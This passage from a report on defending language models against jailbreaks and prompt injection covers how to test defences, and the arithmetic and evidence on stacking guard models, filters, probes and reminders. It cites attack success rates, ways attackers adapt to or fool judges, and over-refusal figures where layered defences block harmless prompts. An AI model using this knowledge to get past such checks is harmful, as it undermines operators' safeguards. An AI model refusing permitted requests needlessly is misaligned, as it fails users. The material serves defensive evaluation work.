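Testers should report what the attacker knew and could see, including the defence's design, parameters and scores, and the target's replies. On Llama 3.3, the search by Nasr and colleagues beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked and 95% of the time with it. Testers should also explain how they adapted the attack to the defence, and list the versions that failed. They need to use at least two very different attacks, because results can differ as much as the guard model's 3% and 19%.

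Evaluations should state the query budget with every success rate. Preferably, they should give the rate after one, ten and a hundred attempts, along with the undefended model's rate on the same budget, because a defence meant to make attacks harder should show its benefit in that comparison. Automated attacks may also need a budget in computing time, since a query to a small filter takes far less computation than a query to the target.

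Human testers should know about the defence, and the report should state how many people took part, for how long and for what reward. Nasr and colleagues recommend that inventors who can't afford a contest spend some time trying to break the defence by hand and make it easy for others to try. The results should count the goals that people achieved rather than the share of their submissions that worked. In the contest, 28.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, and 43.7% succeeded when it used spotlighting. Participants earned points for shortening prompts that already worked, so these rates partly reflect how often people resubmitted successful prompts.

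Someone who saw only the attack results might recommend a defence that refuses many harmless prompts, so false refusals need measuring at the same settings as the attack test. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one detector to block 1% of a general collection of instructions, and it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in their benchmark. With the instruction that did best against their rewriting attacker, Vicuna refused 86% of the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts in OR-Bench, compared with 16% without it.

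Finally, testers should repeat the whole attack with different random seeds. When Bayoumi and colleagues did this, the totals came out the same, but about a quarter of the individual requests had a different outcome. A single run can therefore give a fair overall rate without reliably showing which requests are safe. Testers should also repeat the judging, because the judge that Alotaibi and Ahmed used changed its verdict in 4.7% of repeated comparisons. It also refused to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly ones where the attack had worked. Counting those refusals as safe answers would have lowered the genetic search's measured success by 7 to 9 points against most of the defences. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to fool the judge instead of the defence.

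## Choosing and combining defences

No defence described so far stops every kind of attack, so operators often combine several. How much this helps depends on how good each defence is and whether the defences fail on the same prompts.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of attacks, and the system blocks a request if either check flags it. An attack gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, that happens for 4% of attacks. If they miss exactly the same attacks, it happens for 20%, and adding the second check achieved nothing. In general, the share that gets past both is

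$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With two miss rates of 20%, this comes to 0.04 + 0.16ρ. A correlation of 0.4 therefore lets through 10.4% of attacks, more than twice the independent figure.

False refusals also add up, but less so when both checks wrongly block the same requests. If each check wrongly blocks 5% of harmless requests, the pair blocks 9.75% when the mistakes are independent and only 5% when they coincide. A check that works very differently from the existing one may therefore add the most protection and also the most false refusals. The operator could instead block a request only when both checks flag it. If their mistakes are independent, this would cut false refusals to 0.25% but let through 36% of attacks.

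### Whether different defences miss different attacks

A good reason to combine families of defence is that they depend on different things. A vote over altered prompts depends on the attack being fragile, a guard model on recognising harm, and a self-review on the target's judgement of its own answer. A GCG string that fools a guard may still stop working when a few characters change. But some requests are easy to disguise from any check, and many checks are language models with similar training, so they may miss the same attacks.

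The clearest evidence that it helps to combine defences that work differently comes from a related problem, checking the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks on 560 actions that should be blocked. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% of them and a language model acting as judge missed 10.5%, but only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if the misses were independent. When two language models each missed 10.5%, 5.2% got past both, almost five times the expected 1.1%.

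Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}$$

Here P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. The rules and the judge together were equivalent to about 2.1 layers, and the two judges to about 1.3. Using judges from different companies did not make their misses independent.

Both the rules and the judges count as auxiliary-model verification, so a check's family is a poor guide to which other checks it will overlap with. A guard model and a self-review belong to different families, but both use a language model to check whether a text is harmful.

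Yang's result has limits. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the checks, and the rules missed 53% of harmful actions in a set about cloud systems, which the rules weren't written for. On another team's data, where every check missed most cases, the rules' and judges' misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) still lists as an open question whether the layers protecting an agent fail independently enough to give real assurance.

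Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven jailbreak defences on Vicuna. The layers were the perplexity filter, guard model, refusal instruction and vote described in the last section, plus a filter for odd tokens and two probes that read the target's activations. They used a genetic search to attack each layer separately. Excluding the guard model, the correlation between any two layers' failures was between 0.49 and 0.65. But the results of two runs of the same attack on undefended Vicuna had a correlation of 0.62. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, so a high correlation doesn't show that two defences share a weakness.

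They then attacked the assembled stacks. The table's prediction is the share of requests for which the attack had beaten every layer on its own.

| Stack | Attack success, strongest layer alone | Predicted for the stack | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter and odd-token filter | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Two probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| One probe and the instruction | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Odd-token filter and vote | 65% | 59% | 66% |
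| Six layers, without the guard | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| All seven layers | 3% | 2% | 2% |

No pair did better than its stronger member. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between the layers, but much of it may come from chance variation between runs of the attack. The search succeeded on 74% of requests with no defence. With a correlation of 0.62 between runs, two undefended runs would both succeed on only about 67% of requests. The same method would therefore predict that two useless layers cut attack success from 74% to 67%. Either way, an operator can't calculate a stack's strength from separate tests of its layers and has to attack the whole system.

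The interactions are easier to see in the false refusals, because no attack search was involved. When the seven layers were tested separately, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one of them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused alone. The instruction and the vote both change how the target answers, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

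The guard alone refused 26 of those prompts. Adding six layers more than tripled the false refusals, and the gain in security was too small to distinguish from chance. The extra layers might help more against the attacker that rewrote its prompts, since the instruction stopped that attacker more often than the guard did.

Shang and Wei report more encouraging results from combining goal prioritisation, Llama Guard 3 and SmoothLLM on two small open models. Pairs of defences improved protection by an average of 62% over a single defence, and all three together by 72%. These are relative gains against attacks that didn't adapt to the defences, so they don't show how many attacks would still succeed if the attacker knew the combination.

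### Combinations across stages

Luo and Han give the most specific recommendations. Their CASCADE framework selects combinations in four steps.

1. Pick the five representative attacks mentioned earlier, based on how well they work on undefended models.
2. Measure how much each defence, and each combination within a stage, reduces answer quality. Among configurations with the same number of defences, keep the best four.
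3. Run the five attacks against the remaining configurations, and choose the preferred ones at each stage for security, usefulness or low memory.
4. Join those choices across stages, remove the ones that most reduce answer quality, and attack the rest.

The results from the third step also allow a rough check on whether the defences work independently. The "expected" column below is the product of the shares of attack success that remain after each defence alone. It is approximate because the figures are averages over five attacks.

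| Defences combined | Expected cut in attack success | Measured cut |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter and Prompt Guard 2, on prompts | 63% | 70% |
| Perplexity filter and GPT-OSS-Safeguard, on prompts | 76% | 76% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard, on prompts | 91% | 87% |
| Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on answers | 90% | 84% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, on answers | 97% | 87% |

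The guards missed many of the same attacks, so three of them checking the same answers left about 13% of the original attack success, four times the 3% expected if their misses were independent. This fits Yang's finding that a second language model adds less than its own accuracy suggests. The perplexity filter and a guard together stopped about as many attacks as independence would predict, or more. But the filter also blocks many harmless prompts, and none of the final recommendations includes it.

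| Priority | Checks on the prompt | Checks on the answer | Cut in attack success | Change in answer quality | Added parameters | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard, then a self-reminder | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion | 2.16 seconds |
| Usefulness | Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard | Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 seconds |
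| Low memory | Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard | None | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | None |

The security option leaves 2.6% of the original attack success, about half the 5.4% that the usefulness option leaves, but it adds more than four times as much delay. The low-memory option uses a fifth as many parameters as the usefulness option but leaves about two and a half times as much attack success.

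Luo and Han chose these combinations using attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, then tested them on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with a different set of 200 harmful goals. The security option cut attack success by 96% to 100%, the usefulness option by 92% to 96%, and the low-memory option by 85% to 90%. On 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the security and usefulness options wrongly refused 7% to 8%, and the low-memory option refused 1.2%. But the low-memory option reduced general answer quality the most on both models, so neither measure of usefulness is enough by itself.

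Almost all the recommended defences are guard models. The self-reminder is the only self-processing defence, and there is no input permutation because the procedure eliminated SmoothLLM at the second step. The procedure also never tests defences that do poorly alone but might work well together. Luo and Han acknowledge that it treats the stages as independent. The false refusals in the seven-layer stack give reason to doubt that assumption. All the attacks used a single message, and nobody adapted them to the defences. The 97.4% is therefore a reason to try the combination, but it doesn't show how well the combination would hold up against a determined attacker.

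### Refusing more, or telling harm apart better

A defence can stop more attacks by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this effect "safety shift" in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*. They distinguish it from "harmfulness discrimination", in which the model treats harmful and harmless requests more differently. They asked a model whether it would refuse each request and compared the probability it gave to refusing with and without each defence.

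Safety reminders and fine-tuning mostly caused a safety shift. Having the model first restate the user's intention or describe an attached image mostly improved discrimination. Random noise had little effect, probably because the attacks didn't depend on exact wording. Most of the tests used LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads images and text, but the same two effects appeared in a check on the text-only Llama 3.1 8B.

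The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA on MOSSBench, a benchmark that includes harmless requests that look suspicious. SafeDecoding uses a fine-tuned copy of the model to steer the original model's choice of words.

| Defence | Main effect | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 14% | 97% |
| Safety instruction | Shift | 32% | 96% |
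| Example conversations | Shift | 37% | 95% |
| Fine-tuning | Shift | 50% | 88% |
| Intention analysis | Discrimination | 20% | 99% |
| Examples and fine-tuning | Shift, twice | 65% | 77% |
| Examples and SafeDecoding | Shift, twice | 55% | 87% |
| Safety instruction and intention analysis | One of each | 51% | 86% |

Combining two defences that cause a shift made the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. Long and colleagues conclude that mixing the two kinds gives a better balance. The table supports this only weakly, because combining examples with SafeDecoding did slightly better on both measures than the mixed pair. On the 13-billion-parameter version, adding intention analysis to the safety instruction raised refusals of harmful requests only from 47% to 49% and lowered answers to harmless ones from 92% to 90%.

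Defences that act on the same model can also strengthen each other. On another benchmark, the smaller model refused 15% of harmful requests with the examples alone, 20% with fine-tuning alone, and 60% with both. Two independent checks that stopped 15% and 20% of requests would together stop only 32%. The multiplication at the start of this section applies to separate checks that can each block a request, not to several changes that all push one model towards refusing.

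The distinction is also useful for guard models, though Long and colleagues didn't study them. Lowering a guard's threshold makes it flag more harmless prompts as well as more attacks, while training it on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks can help it tell them from real attacks. An operator who sees a new layer stop more attacks should check whether lowering the threshold on an existing layer would have stopped as many.

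### A hobbyist running an open model at home

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has all the access a defence could need, including access to the model's parameters and activations. But a guard model, a reminder or a vote is separate from the weights, so the user can load the model without it. The user can also fine-tune the model to refuse less. A developer who releases weights therefore can't rely on any of the three kinds of defence to stop users who want harmful answers.

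The defence can still protect a cooperative owner from accidents. The main concerns are bad advice, a child using the computer, and web pages or documents containing instructions that hijack the model. Memory is usually the tightest limit, and a 7-billion-parameter guard model would roughly double the memory needed for a target of the same size. Running ten altered copies of each prompt would be slow on a home computer.

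The best first step is to choose a model with thorough safety training. In Kim and Cho's tests, a model with such training and no added defence did better than less thoroughly trained models with a self-reminder. A self-reminder and an occasional self-review can then be added without keeping a second model in memory. If the model reads outside text, Prompt Guard 2 is a reasonable addition because its 86 million parameters need only about 0.2 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each. Fluent jailbreaks will still often work, and small models are poor at checking themselves.

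If the hobbyist lets friends use the model through a web page, a guard on prompts and answers becomes worth the memory it uses, because the friends can send text but can't remove the checks.

### A firm adding a chatbot through an API

A firm that rents a model through an API can write the system prompt, change the user's message, and check inputs and outputs. It usually can't read activations, run RAIN or control the tokeniser. The provider's safeguards should cover the most dangerous subjects, so the firm mostly has to guard against harmful advice to customers, leaked data, embarrassing answers, and misuse of any tools the chatbot controls. It also loses customers when the chatbot refuses requests needlessly.

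Guard models suit this case best. Luo and Han's usefulness option needs about 70 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, and the low-memory option needs about 14. A firm that can't run either could use a hosted moderation service, after testing it on the firm's own traffic. A self-reminder adds little computation, but the firm should test it together with the guard in case the combination causes new refusals. SmoothLLM would add far more computation.

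A firm also has an advantage over general chat services because its chatbot has a narrow job. A furniture shop's chatbot can refuse questions about medicine without deciding whether the person means harm. If the chatbot can issue refunds, ordinary code can enforce a maximum amount. Yang's results suggest that a fixed rule like this would complement a model's judgement better than a second model would, provided someone writes rules for the actions that matter.

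The firm remains exposed to attacks spread over several messages and to changes it doesn't control. When Yang requested one version of Claude through a coding tool, another version answered in 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those only a field in the log showed the switch. The firm should record which model answered each request and repeat its tests when the model changes. It should also measure what each layer adds to the whole stack. Yang added rules that cut the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the stack of judges already stopped every extra case the new rules caught.

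### A developer serving a frontier model

The developer of a frontier model can train the model, read its activations, and look for patterns across accounts. It also faces the most serious harms, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and some of its attackers have skill, money and time. But even a small false refusal rate affects many people.

The strongest case here is for training the model to reason about a safety policy and adding classifiers for the few most dangerous subjects. A check that needs little computation can screen all the traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to a larger model. Anthropic's system does this with a probe and a classifier, which make relatively few of the same mistakes. Reviewing conversations later, suspending accounts and fixing weaknesses quickly can address some of what gets through.

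Input permutation is hard to justify at this scale. Even if the developer ran ten altered copies only for the 5.5% of traffic that Anthropic's probe escalates, the nine extra runs would add about 50% to the target's total computation. Anthropic's probe and classifier add far less.

Attackers who can run long searches may still find universal jailbreaks, and narrow classifiers don't protect against harms outside their subjects. All of these protections depend on the weights staying secret. A thief who copied them could run the model without the classifiers, the monitoring or the account limits, and would have as much control over it as the hobbyist has over an open model. Preventing theft of the weights is therefore part of this developer's defence against jailbreaks.
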